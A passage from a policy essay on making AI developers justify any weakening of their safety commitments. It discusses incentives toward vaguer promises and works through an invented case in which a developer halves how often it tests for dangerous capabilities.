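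One body could also apply the same standard to several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a single pilot exercise in which METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four took part voluntarily, so a company that expected to lose a ruling could decline next time. The test needs somebody who can judge a company's reasons for weakening a commitment, and outside bodies are much closer to having the skill to do this than the power to make companies submit to it.

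### The incentive to promise less

Requiring companies to justify weakening their commitments burdens only those that made commitments. A developer that promises to test "regularly" can double the time between tests without changing the wording of its promise, while one that promised to test every three months would have to justify the same change. The requirement might therefore encourage companies to make vaguer commitments. Finance ministers have the same incentive under the Covenant, but a company can act on it much faster by redrafting its framework.

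Nobody seems to have measured how strong this effect would be, so the premise that the gain outweighs it is the least certain of the five. Several things would limit the effect. California's law requires the largest developers to promise something, though the promises can be vague. A firm promise also helps a company recruit people who care about safety. And the burden is light for a company with good reasons, if the evaluator works quickly.

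The rule could also allow experiments. A developer might label a new safeguard a six-month trial in advance, so that ending it on schedule would not count as a backward step. Developers would be tempted to call everything a trial, so a safeguard should become an ordinary commitment once the developer renews it. Even then, some would end a trial just to avoid the commitment.

A legal minimum for what frameworks must contain, such as a maximum interval between model tests, would protect better against vagueness. Without that minimum, the burden-shifting test would probably work for companies that want to be trusted and do little about those that never promised much. It might still be worth having, since the first group includes companies with some of the most capable models. But a voluntary version could do harm by leading careful companies to make less specific commitments, which is a good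 reason to try it first on a few precise ones.

### An invented case: from three months to six

A hypothetical developer has promised to test its most capable model for dangerous capabilities every three months, and wants to change this to every six. Comparing the old and new wording is enough to show a backward step.

If a dangerous capability is equally likely to appear at any time between two tests, the new schedule raises the average delay before the company discovers it from one and a half months to three, and the longest possible delay from three months to six.

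Under California's law, the company could publish a sentence about focusing its staff on the most valuable work. Under the proposed test, it would owe something more like this invented statement:

> From 1 March 2027 the company will run its full dangerous-capability tests every six months instead of every three. This weakens an existing commitment, because a dangerous capability could go unnoticed for up to six months. Each full round occupies twelve testers for six weeks, so the present schedule takes 24 weeks a year. The latest models get almost every question right in the cybersecurity tests, so these tests no longer show how dangerous a model is. Running two fewer rounds will give the testers twelve weeks to build better tests. The company considered hiring more testers, but they would need eight months of training. It also considered an outside laboratory, which would run two rounds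 a year for $3 million but cannot yet store the models securely. Postponing the next release would free the testers once, but the shortage would return the following year. Tests for biological weapons will stay on the three-month schedule. For other dangers, the company will run short automated tests every two weeks, and a worrying result will trigger a full round immediately. In the last four full rounds, testers found nothing that the short tests had missed. The old schedule returns on 1 March 2028 unless the company justifies the change again. An outside evaluator has read the test records and planning papers, and its opinion accompanies this statement, along with the company's replies to public comments.

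This is a respectable case because it includes an admission of the loss, a safety reason for accepting it, and protection for the tests where a missed problem could do the most harm. An evaluator could still reject it on several grounds.

The evidence for the short tests is weak. If each full round had a one in four chance of catching something the short tests miss, four full rounds in a row would still catch nothing extra about 32 per cent of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). The company could strengthen this evidence by running the short tests on older models in which full rounds had found a dangerous capability. If the short tests missed that capability, the justification would fail.

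The alternatives may become available later. If the outside laboratory could make its storage secure by June, the company would have a reason to test less often for three months, but not for a year. The evaluator should then approve the change only until June. After that, $3 million would be a weak excuse for continuing to test less often if the company was spending hundreds of millions on each model.

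The company's real reason may also differ from the published one. The evaluator might find messages from January in which managers chose six months to meet a release date, and planning papers written only in February. The company would then have looked for reasons only after deciding. It would also lose if it refused to show the messages or the test records and the remaining evidence left the evaluator undecided.

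The strongest objection would come from the speed of AI progress. METR found, and White's letter confirmed, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Suppose the invented developer's progress has also doubled, from one unit of capability a month to two. Its models gained three units between tests when it made the promise. They now gain six units in three months, and would gain twelve in six. Faster progress has already halved the protection that the three-month schedule gave, much as inflation reduces the value of a benefit. To restore that protection, the company would have to test every six weeks.
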